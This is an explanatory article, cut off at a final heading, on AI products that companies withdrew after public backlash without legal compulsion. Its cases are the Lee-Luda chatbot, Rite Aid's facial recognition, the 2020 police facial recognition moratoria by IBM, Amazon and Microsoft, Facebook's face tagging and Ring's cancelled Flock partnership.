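# Lawful AI products withdrawn after public backlash, and what predicted the reversal

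## What counts as a lawful AI product withdrawn under public pressure

Companies sometimes withdraw an AI product, or switch off one of its features, because people object to it, even though no law, court or regulator requires them to. Between 2020 and 2026 this happened to facial recognition software, home cameras, chatbots, image generators and companion apps. In two cases, users made the company bring back something they were attached to. Companies seldom give public anger as their reason, so the cause of a withdrawal is often uncertain.

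### Terms

A withdrawal is a company's decision to remove, pause, restrict or not launch a product or feature it had released or announced. Reversal is a broader term for any change to a deployment decision under public pressure, including the return of something the company had removed. A withdrawn product counts as lawful if nobody with legal power had required its removal when the company decided to withdraw it, even if the company faced lawsuits or an open investigation. Its lawfulness is contested if a regulator, a lawsuit or a later ruling challenged it.

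Backlash is public objection, organised or widely shared, from users, affected people, staff, unions, campaigners or politicians. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies a narrower test. It covers 43 disputes and includes only those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, which leaves out general online discussion. That rule suits a study of accountability, but it would exclude cases in which a company withdrew a product because embarrassing screenshots had spread, before anyone had made a specific demand. The paper also counts regulators among those who contest AI systems. A study of voluntary withdrawals has to exclude them, because a regulator's order is compulsion, while a senator's angry letter still counts as backlash. An investigation that has opened but not concluded is hard to place in either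 category.

A product's users operate it, and its subjects are the people it acts on, such as shoppers whose faces a camera scans. Users who dislike a product can stop using it, and the company can see that they have. Subjects usually have no account to close and may not know that the product exists, so their objections tend to reach the company through journalists, campaign groups or politicians.

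The nearest academic term is algorithm abandonment. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organisation's decision to stop developing, deploying or using a system because of its actual or potential harms, and divides the process into six phases. The paper examines 40 campaigns, 24 of which had ended in abandonment. Its cases overlap with lawful withdrawals but also include public bodies and forced removals, such as an Arkansas formula for allocating home care that the state gave up after a court invalidated it.

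Social licence is the informal public acceptance that an activity needs in addition to legal permission. The phrase comes from mining, and most accounts credit it to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold producer Placer Dome, who used it at a meeting with World Bank staff in 1997. A year earlier, waste had poured out of the Marcopper mine in the Philippines, in which Placer Dome held a large minority stake. Mining companies were learning that a government permit did not stop villagers from blocking a road. The term then spread to other resource projects, such as pipelines, forestry and wind farms. Nobody issues a social licence, so a company generally finds out that it lacked one when people start to resist. Critics also complain that a company can claim to have one and nobody can check. The idea fits software imperfectly because the people a chatbot affects may be scattered over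 a whole country, whereas a mining company can find and talk to a mine's neighbours.

Withdrawals take one of four forms. A company may remove the product permanently. It may pause the product and relaunch it, usually with changes to its defaults, safeguards or audience. It may restrict the product to some users, as the image generator Midjourney did when it ended its free trial and kept the service for paying users. Or it may cancel something it has announced but not launched, as Amazon's camera company Ring did with a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras.

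It can take time to tell whether a product has been removed or only paused. *Killed by AI*, a hobbyist's online catalogue of 74 discontinued AI products, lists the Gemini assistant's feature for generating pictures of people, which Google stopped after 21 days in 2024. Google restored the feature for paying subscribers later that year.

### Lee-Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee-Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and drew more than 750,000 users in 20 days, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). Users liked how natural it sounded. Then screenshots circulated, including one in which the bot replied that it "really hates" lesbians and called them "creepy". Other users complained that it insulted people with disabilities.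 Meanwhile, people on online boards had been trading advice on how to steer the bot into talking about sex.

Lee-Luda's natural tone came from private chats that Scatter Lab had collected through another of its products. People submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging service, to the company's Science of Love app to learn how much affection the other person felt. According to the regulator's count, reported in the Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, drawn from Science of Love and a sister app. The company put another 100 million messages, written by women in their twenties, into a database of possible replies. Lee-Luda answered users by picking one of these stored messages and sending it, so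 a sentence that a woman had once typed to her boyfriend could turn up word for word in a stranger's chat.

Accounts differ on how much personal information the bot disclosed. Kim Bo-eun (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that its answers contained names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, denied this in an interview with Kim Jung-min and Sarah Chea (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, saying that the company had stripped letters and numbers from the database beforehand and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or obscured. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had left names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data, but this does not settle whether the screenshots were real.

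By 10 January 2021, a growing online movement wanted the service suspended, Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*. Scatter Lab suspended it on 12 January. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, opened an investigation the same day in response to the press coverage, so it is unclear from the timing whether the company acted out of fear of the public or of the regulator. The company apologised for the discriminatory remarks and promised that the bot would return once the firm had "fixed its weaknesses". While investigators were visiting its office, it still maintained that there was "no legal issue" over consent, Asia Economy reported. On 15 January it announced that it would destroy the reply database and the model after the investigations, and a company official said this was because of users' concerns, according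 to Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

The suspension passes the test for a lawful withdrawal because no authority had ordered it. But on 28 April 2021 the commission found eight violations of the privacy statute and imposed 103.3 million won in penalties, about 170 won (15 US cents) for each person whose chats the company had used. The apps' login terms mentioned "new service development", and the commission ruled that nobody reading those words could have foreseen a chatbot. It also objected that Scatter Lab had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent and had collected data on children under 14 without asking their guardians, as Jo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The commission's chair conceded that the experts it consulted had disagreed, so although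 Scatter Lab's position in January proved wrong, it was not obviously absurd at the time.

The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled later, in June 2025. It also found that Scatter Lab had lacked meaningful consent and rejected the argument that training the bot was exempt as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won. Scatter Lab had appealed by July, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025).

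Lee-Luda 2.0 appeared in October 2022, 21 months after the suspension, with a generative model that composes its own sentences in place of the retrieval system. This was the largest technical change, and Scatter Lab executive Kim Jong-youn said the company made it in response to the complaint about private messages, although its apology had been about hateful speech. The company also asked Science of Love users for consent again. Kim explained that the original safeguards failed because Scatter Lab had tested the bot on some 2,000 people for six months and banned the offensive keywords that came up, but the 820,000 people who then talked to it found others. Kim also described letters from people who missed the bot, including one whom Lee-Luda had wished a happy birthday when their parents forgot. In 2023 SK Telecom put 15 billion won into the company, as Shin reported in *SK Telecom invests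 in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*.

### Rite Aid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, used compulsion against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had gathered and any algorithms built with them. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations but was glad to have an agreement, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*.

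The FTC (2023) alleged in its court complaint that cameras in Rite Aid stores had compared every shopper's face with a watchlist of tens of thousands of suspected troublemakers, many of them enrolled from blurry pictures. The software alerted staff to matches, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. Thousands of the matches were wrong. One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and in another case called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with the technology were in areas where they were not.

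Rite Aid had already switched off its facial recognition cameras in July 2020, after Reuters investigated the programme and more than three years before the ban. Nobody had ordered it to do so, and the 2023 order blocked a relaunch. Commentators who cite the ban as the end of Rite Aid's facial recognition are therefore mistaken. A count of withdrawals under public pressure should include the 2020 decision and leave out the 2023 order. The order had little left to restrict after Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

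### Evidence that backlash was the cause

The best evidence that a company withdrew a product under public pressure is its own statement that it acted because people objected. Such an admission is mildly embarrassing, which is a reason to believe it. But a company under investigation may prefer to appear responsive to users rather than forced to act by regulators. When Scatter Lab said it decided to destroy the Lee-Luda data because of users' concerns, two government agencies were already investigating that data.

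Internal documents and insiders' accounts come next. They can contradict a company's public story, but they have to bear on the decision itself. The FTC quoted an internal Rite Aid presentation that argued for expanding the facial recognition programme and listed "media attention and customer acceptance" as the only risk. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal the technology to customers or the press, although the company had told Reuters that it informed customers through store signs and its online privacy policy. The presentation is good evidence that Rite Aid foresaw a backlash and gave no thought to wrongful accusations. It is much weaker evidence of why the company ended the programme in July 2020, because it predates that decision and nobody has published a record of how the company reached it.

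Often the only evidence that public pressure caused a withdrawal is its timing. Rite Aid dropped facial recognition soon after Reuters asked about it, and Meyer (2023), in *Rite Aid ‘left its customers facing humiliation,’ says FTC*, treats the investigation as the trigger. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rite Aid Drops Facial Recognition Tech*, the company said it based the decision partly on "a larger industry conversation", as other technology companies were rethinking facial recognition and its usefulness looked uncertain. Both accounts can be true. The larger companies had pulled back a month earlier amid public protest, so Rite Aid may have been responding indirectly to backlash.

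The timing of a withdrawal is weak evidence that public pressure caused it, because AI products are often withdrawn for ordinary commercial reasons. *Killed by AI* attributes most of its entries to newer models, high costs, acquisitions or lack of interest, and only a few to "Public Backlash". The compiler chose these labels and some are debatable, but the proportions are still reason for caution. Johnson and colleagues add that public sources may conceal other motives, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections. Timing is stronger evidence when the withdrawal came within days of the backlash, when the company was still promoting the product the week before, and when it had no replacement ready.

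### Features to compare

Very different products can be compared on seven features. The first is whether the people affected were users or subjects. The second is whether the product was opt-in, meaning off until a person agreed to it, or opt-out, meaning on until the person refused. The third is the kind of objection, because some complaints, such as those about bad answers, have a technical fix, while others are about the product existing at all. The fourth is how easily the company could remove the product, both technically and financially. A company gives up an experimental bot more readily than a system that other products or large contracts depend on. The other three are the company's stated reason, the number of days to reversal, and whether the reversal lasted.

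| Feature | Lee-Luda, 2021 | Rite Aid's facial recognition, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | Users who received abusive replies; subjects whose chats the company reused | Subjects: shoppers |
| Default | On, through a clause in another app's login terms | On for everyone who entered an equipped store |
| Kind of objection | Hateful speech, sexual misuse, private data | Hidden surveillance, false accusations, racial bias |
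| Ease of removal | High: one free bot on one platform | High: the stores could trade without it |
| Stated reason | Discriminatory remarks | Industry trend and doubtful usefulness |
| Days to reversal | 20 from launch | Nearly eight years from first use, but the same month as the Reuters report |
| Whether it lasted | No, relaunched after 21 months | Yes, until the chain closed |

The number of days before withdrawal depends on the starting date. Lee-Luda was public from its first day, so the count can start at launch. Rite Aid began using its system in October 2012, but for most of the following years few shoppers knew enough to object. To measure the force of public pressure on a product like that, the count has to start on the day the public found out.

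## Facial recognition for police: IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

The industry debate that Rite Aid cited in July 2020 was mainly about the police. A month earlier, within four days, IBM had left the general facial recognition business, Amazon had suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft had promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until Congress passed a law governing it. No law, court or regulator had required any of these steps. Critics had been pressing the companies, especially Amazon, for about two years. Some complained that the software made more mistakes with women and dark-skinned people. Others opposed police use even if the software made no mistakes.

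### How face matching works

Facial recognition software uses a neural network to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. Engineers train the network on a very large set of labelled photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. As a result, no single number represents a simple feature such as the width of the nose. To compare two faces, the software measures how close their lists are and reports a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match.

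The threshold matters far more in a police search than when a phone checks its owner's face, because the police compare one face with a whole database. If the software wrongly matches strangers at a rate *f*, and the database holds *N* photographs of other people, a search returns *N* × *f* false matches on average. For example, if a strict threshold gives one wrong match per million pairs of strangers, searching 25,000 arrest photos for a man who is not among them returns an average of one false match in every 40 searches. If the police lower the threshold and the rate rises to one in 10,000, the same search returns an average of 2.5 false matches each time.

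| False-match rate (illustrative) | False matches per search, 25,000 photos | False matches per search, 1 million photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (strict threshold) | 0.025 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 (lower threshold) | 2.5 | 100 |

A strict threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the database, so investigators with few leads have a reason to prefer a low one. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition, set no threshold. Its system returned the five closest faces for every search, according to *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). An officer who searched for someone outside the database would get five wrong faces.

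In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition on Congress. It searched for all 535 members in a database of 25,000 public arrest photos, according to *Thoughts On Machine Learning Accuracy*, a post by Amazon's cloud computing division. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, or one in 19. The test made about 13.4 million comparisons, so an error rate of roughly two per million was enough to produce those matches. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent. Amazon answered that it told police to use at least 95 percent, and on the same day it published a recommendation of 99. The Project On Government Oversight noted that an earlier Amazon blog post about police work had used 85 percent as its example.

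### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini (2019), a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a House committee, that facial analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The experience led to the audit that did most to make bias in this software a public issue.

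*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, that labels faces as male or female. Between 80 and 86 percent of the people in two existing test sets had lighter skin, so the researchers assembled their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The portraits came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose for the high share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

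IBM's product misclassified 12 percent of all the faces, but its error rate was more than a hundred times higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini told Congress that error rates reached 47 percent for women with the darkest skin, where random guessing would give 50 percent.

| Product and year of test | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
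|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| Amazon, 2018 | 31.4% | about 1% | about 7% | 0% | 8.7% |

The African portraits were generally of lower resolution than the European ones, which could have produced the gap by itself. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the South African portraits, which were as sharp as the European ones and included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. The pattern held, and Microsoft's classifier made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, mislabelling 23.8 percent of them. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour was the only cause, since facial shape or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data might also contribute. They left face matching to future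 work.

Amazon's figures come from a second audit, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, and from the press report *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* (2019), which gave the rounded rates. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, had an error rate for this group about as high as the others had started with. IBM responded by building a more varied database of a million faces, which it told the Associated Press the audit had informed, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). IBM took the pictures from Flickr without asking the people in them, which drew a new complaint about consent.

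Amazon disputed the second audit a day after it came out. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, objected in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the audit had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition's facial analysis tool labels a face as smiling or female, while police use a separate tool that matches faces. Wood added that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not stated their confidence threshold. Amazon had run its own gender test on 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference. It had also searched for parliamentarians' faces among a million others and got no false matches at a 99 percent confidence threshold. Wood did not say how many true matches that threshold would miss.

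Twenty-six researchers published a reply, summarised in Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. They argued that bias in facial analysis is a reason to worry about matching too, because the two often share methods. They also pointed out that Amazon had sorted its pictures by ethnicity, which is a poor guide to skin colour, and that the test data was available under licence. Washington County's sheriff had admitted to not following the advice on the intended threshold setting.

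Wood was right that nobody can calculate a false-match rate from a test of gender labels, so the audits did not measure how often Rekognition would lead police to the wrong person. His defence based on the threshold was weak, because an Amazon customer was already working without one, in an arrangement Amazon had helped to design. When a news report disclosed this, Wood defended the practice by saying that humans reviewed every lead, and an Amazon spokesman praised police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". POGO reported that Amazon soon went back to recommending a 99 percent threshold.

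In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published direct evidence on matching. Many of the 189 algorithms it tested produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. NIST did not test Amazon's algorithm. Wood had explained that Rekognition runs only on Amazon's own cloud, so NIST could not download it. Of the three American companies, only Microsoft had submitted algorithms to the agency, and in a 2018 review these ranked first or second in accuracy among entries from about 150 companies, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*.

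### Two years of pressure on Amazon

The ACLU disclosed in May 2018 that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police forces, then led a coalition against the sales (ACLU, 2020). Nearly 100 civil rights, religious, community and labour organisations joined that year (ACLU, 2021). The Congressional Black Caucus, Amazon employees, a group of shareholders and academic researchers also objected before May 2019, according to Buolamwini. Some investors feared that the product would expose the company to lawsuits. In April 2019 the researchers, in their reply to Wood, also formally asked Amazon to stop selling to the police. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*, reported that the signatories worked at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and elsewhere. The number of signatories later grew to more than 70.

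None of this changed Amazon's sales policy. Wood wrote that the company had received no reports of misuse by law enforcement in more than two years. In May 2019 a shareholder proposal to stop sales to governments won about 2 percent of the votes, and one calling for an independent study of the risks won about 28 percent. That month San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, which suggested that campaigners could get further with a city council than with Amazon. Amazon did support national legislation. Johnson and colleagues list discrediting critics among the tactics that owners of a contested algorithm use to avoid scrutiny. Wood's phrase "false and misleading conclusions" is a fair example, though part of his argument was sound.

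The two complaints called for different remedies. A company can answer a complaint about error rates by improving the software, as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had all done. Johnson and colleagues call this repair. Better accuracy does not help people who object to police being able to identify anyone in a crowd, and it may make matters worse for them.

Microsoft had accepted some of the critics' concerns before 2020. In December 2018 its president, Brad Smith, warned that facial recognition could lead to bias, intrusions on privacy and mass surveillance by governments, and he called for regulation. In 2019 he said the company had refused to supply a California police agency that wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras.

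### The announcements of June 2020

George Floyd, a Black man, died on 25 May 2020 after a white Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck for several minutes, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress who were sponsoring a police reform bill. He told them that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software (IBM, 2020). *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) reported that the company also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for those purposes. *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) added that IBM would stop developing and researching the technology too.

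Amazon followed two days later with a statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company said that Congress seemed ready to regulate and that a year might be enough time to do it. Organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the service. On 11 June, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new regulations* (2020).

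| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, for all customers | Police use of Rekognition's facial recognition | Sales to US police departments |
| For how long | No end date | One year | Until Congress passes a suitable law |
| What remained possible | Systems built for a particular client | Use by child-protection groups and businesses; federal agencies unclear | Sales to businesses, foreign police and possibly federal agencies |
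| Known US police customers for the product | None prominent by 2020 | Two forces | None |

Microsoft had no US police departments as customers when it made its pledge, so it gave up no existing police business. A week later Smith declined to extend the pledge to federal law enforcement, saying only that no federal agency was then a customer and that the company would not allow uses that put people's rights at risk. The ACLU had just released emails in which Microsoft tried to sell its product to the Drug Enforcement Administration between September 2017 and December 2018. The agency tested the software but, as of November 2018, had not bought it because critics were attacking the FBI's use of similar technology, FedScoop reported. Criticism of one agency had therefore discouraged another from buying before any supplier withdrew. In response to Microsoft's pledge, a former acting intelligence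 director called for the company to be excluded from federal contracts, and President Trump retweeted him.

The timing makes public anger the most likely cause. Amazon had resisted the same demand for two years but gave in 16 days after Floyd's death, although neither the software nor the evidence about it had changed in those 16 days. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company did not say why it acted when it did. Microsoft came closest to admitting the influence of public anger when Smith spoke of a moment that called on the company "to listen more". Microsoft had also done better in NIST's tests than almost any competitor, which suggests that error rates did not drive its decision.

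The earlier campaign probably mattered as well, though its effect can't be separated from that of the protests in June 2020. By then the ACLU and the researchers had made a specific demand of Amazon, attached a well-known name to it, and produced figures that reporters could quote. IBM also gave up little revenue by leaving facial recognition, according to a person familiar with its decision, who told CNBC that the company had reached it over several months for both business and ethical reasons. If so, the protests prompted IBM's announcement but were only part of the cause.

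### What became of the promises

Congress did not pass rules on facial recognition during Amazon's one-year pause, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice (*Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). The 2020 announcement had covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", but Amazon's 2022 proxy statement described a narrower moratorium on police departments' use of one feature, face comparison, in connection with criminal investigations. That wording leaves out federal agencies and police work outside criminal investigations.

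The difference became important in January 2024, when FedScoop found that a Justice Department list of AI systems included an FBI project using Rekognition. According to the list, the bureau was customising the service to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos. The entry did not mention facial recognition. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium applied to the FBI. A spokesperson replied that it was false to suggest that Amazon had relaxed the moratorium and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating it. The reply did not settle whether the FBI was allowed to use face comparison. By early 2026 the bureau's listed AI uses had more than doubled to 50, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. That increase is not evidence about Rekognition in particular.

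Charles Forrest, a former employee, made a more direct accusation in a British lawsuit, claiming that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement during the moratorium. Amazon denied breaking its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Outsiders cannot check, because only Amazon knows which customers have face comparison switched on.

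IBM stretched the wording of its 2020 letter without breaking it. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract from the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that was to include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with the letter because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance. Readers of the 2020 headlines would have expected IBM to turn the contract down.

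Microsoft's promise has held up best, at least on paper. In 2022 the company began requiring customers to apply for access to face matching, and it retired the tool that guessed a person's gender, which *Gender Shades* had tested. In 2024 it changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI service to ban facial recognition by US police. Congress has not passed the law that would release Microsoft from its pledge.

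### The effect on police use

The withdrawals probably changed police use of facial recognition very little. No published count compares police searches before and after June 2020, but The Independent observed in 2021 that most departments bought from lesser-known firms. These included NEC of Japan, Idemia of France, the American firms Rank One Computing and DataWorks Plus, and Clearview AI, which searches photographs copied from the web. According to a Georgetown University study cited by Buolamwini and Gebru, at least 117 million Americans were already in police facial recognition networks by 2016, two years before the ACLU found that Amazon was selling the technology to police.

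In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over a shoplifting he had nothing to do with. It was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States from a false facial recognition match. The state's system came from DataWorks Plus and ran on algorithms from NEC and Rank One. The story broke two weeks after the announcements by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, which would not have prevented the arrest because the police relied on less famous suppliers.

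Laws affected police use more directly than the withdrawals did, because they bind the police whichever company supplies the software. In March 2020, Washington State passed a law that requires police to get a warrant before using the technology in investigations, except in emergencies. About fifteen states had limits of some kind by the end of 2024. The withdrawals may have helped those laws pass by making it respectable to call the technology dangerous, but this is a guess. Amazon and Microsoft also wanted legislation, since clear rules would let them return to the market without taking the blame for it.

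### Facebook's face tagging

Facebook's shutdown of face recognition in November 2021 was a larger withdrawal than IBM's, Amazon's or Microsoft's, and less voluntary. The software compared faces in uploaded photographs with stored templates and suggested whom to tag. Buolamwini told Congress that in 2011 Facebook enrolled all its users without asking for consent. Users therefore had to opt out. The people the software identified were Facebook's own users, unlike the suspects in a police search. Facebook switched the feature off in the European Union in 2012 after an audit by the Irish data protection regulator.

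In the United States the obstacle was a 2008 Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects face geometry. People whose rights a company violates can sue it for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015. A federal appeals court let them proceed as a class in 2019, and in January 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $550 million. After the judge doubted that this was enough, the company raised it to $650 million, and he approved the settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people had filed claims.

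Nine months later the company, which had just renamed itself Meta, announced that it would switch off the system worldwide and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had it turned on. Meta attributed the decision to public concern about facial recognition and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and did not mention the $650 million.

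Facebook's shutdown of the feature only partly meets the test for a lawful withdrawal. The Illinois settlement required Facebook to turn the setting off by default and to delete the templates of the people who had sued unless they agreed to let the company keep them. It did not require a worldwide shutdown, and the case never went to trial, so no court ruled that the feature had broken the law. But the company had paid a very large sum to avoid that ruling, and it could have faced similar claims elsewhere. Texas sued under its own biometric law three months after the shutdown, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Legal risk explains the decision at least as well as backlash does, and the two are hard to separate because the people who objected were the ones suing.

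Meta deleted the templates but kept the underlying technology, and began using face recognition again in October 2024 for narrower purposes. It compared faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of about 50,000 public figures, whom it enrolled automatically but allowed to opt out. It also tested video selfies for recovering locked accounts. It left Texas, Illinois, Britain, the European Union and South Korea out of the first trials, which suggests that the earlier lawsuits and regulators still influenced its decisions. In 2025 it extended the checks to Britain and the European Union on an opt-in basis.

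In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, so that wearers could identify people they were looking at. This would extend the feature from users to people who may not notice the glasses. According to the newspaper, an internal memo from 2025 had suggested launching when the campaign groups likely to object would be busy with other things.

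## Ring's cancelled partnership with Flock Safety

On 12 February 2026 Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, cancelled a planned integration with Flock Safety, whose licence-plate cameras help police trace vehicles. Four days earlier, Ring had aired a Super Bowl advertisement about a lost dog, and many viewers found the advertisement sinister. It was unrelated to Flock, and Ring kept the feature it promoted. At the time, campaigners and a US senator were also pressing Ring for a different concession, which was to drop face recognition.

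### Search Party, Community Requests and the Flock integration

When someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app, Search Party scans footage from nearby outdoor cameras for a similar animal. If it finds one, it alerts the camera's owner, who can send the clip, contact the dog's owner or do nothing, according to Tom's Guide's *Ring will help you find a lost dog*. Ring launched the feature in the United States in October 2025 and turned it on by default, so camera owners have to opt out of the scanning, although they still have to approve the sharing of any clip. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it had found 99 dogs in 90 days. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* compared that with the ten million pets that go missing in America each year and calculated a success rate of about 0.005 percent. That understates the feature's success, since most of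 those pets were never reported to Ring and many are cats.

Ring introduced Community Requests in September 2025 to let local police ask for video. An officer posts a request about an active case in Neighbors, Ring's neighbourhood app, and camera owners in the area can answer or ignore it. The feature replaced a tool that civil liberties groups had attacked for letting police collect footage without a warrant. The main change is that police must now use an outside company's evidence software, according to Tuohy's *Ring cancels its partnership with Flock Safety after surveillance backlash* (2026). The first such company was Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. Owners who share a clip also hand over their home and email addresses, and the police department then controls who sees the video.

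In October 2025, Ring and Flock announced an integration that would have made Flock the second company whose software police could use to post Community Requests. Police would have received only the clips that owners chose to share.

Ring's face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, added to the confusion. It matches visitors' faces against ones the owner has named, so an alert can read "Mom at front door". Ring began rolling it out in the United States and Canada in December 2025. It stays off until the owner turns it on, but the people it scans have no setting to change. Amazon (2025) told Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that Ring deletes unnamed faces after 30 days and keeps named ones until the owner removes them. When Markey asked how Ring would get consent from delivery workers and passers-by, Amazon replied that it reminds owners to obey any law that requires consent.

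### From the announcement to the cancellation

Flock already had a bad reputation among opponents of President Trump's immigration policy. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police were searching Flock's licence-plate data for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Flock denied any relationship with ICE. It also audited searches of data from Illinois, where state law restricts them, and cut off 47 agencies, as Brown reported in *Amazon's Ring cancels controversial partnership with tech company Flock amid privacy concerns*.

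In January 2026, amid nationwide protests against ICE, a post on X that drew nearly 2 million views claimed that the agency could access Ring cameras. The claim was false, because the Flock integration was not running and Ring does not let federal agencies post Community Requests. Some customers nevertheless cancelled their subscriptions or threw away their cameras before the advertisement ran.

The 30-second advertisement ran on 8 February during a game that nearly 125 million people watched, according to Janjevic in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry* (2026). It showed dozens of cameras scanning a neighbourhood until they found the dog. Viewers asked on social media what would stop Ring from searching for a person the same way.

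Two days later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that Ring could combine Search Party with Familiar Faces. Ring had partly addressed this concern in November 2025, when EFF asked whether it could list every camera that had detected a particular person's face if police compelled it to. Ring (2025) replied that it could not, but its answer covered only the systems it had at the time, and EFF was now warning about what Ring might build next.

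On 11 February, Markey (2026) wrote to Jassy demanding an end to Familiar Faces, as he had in October, but did not mention Flock. Ring and Flock announced the cancellation the next day.

### Whether the advertisement caused it

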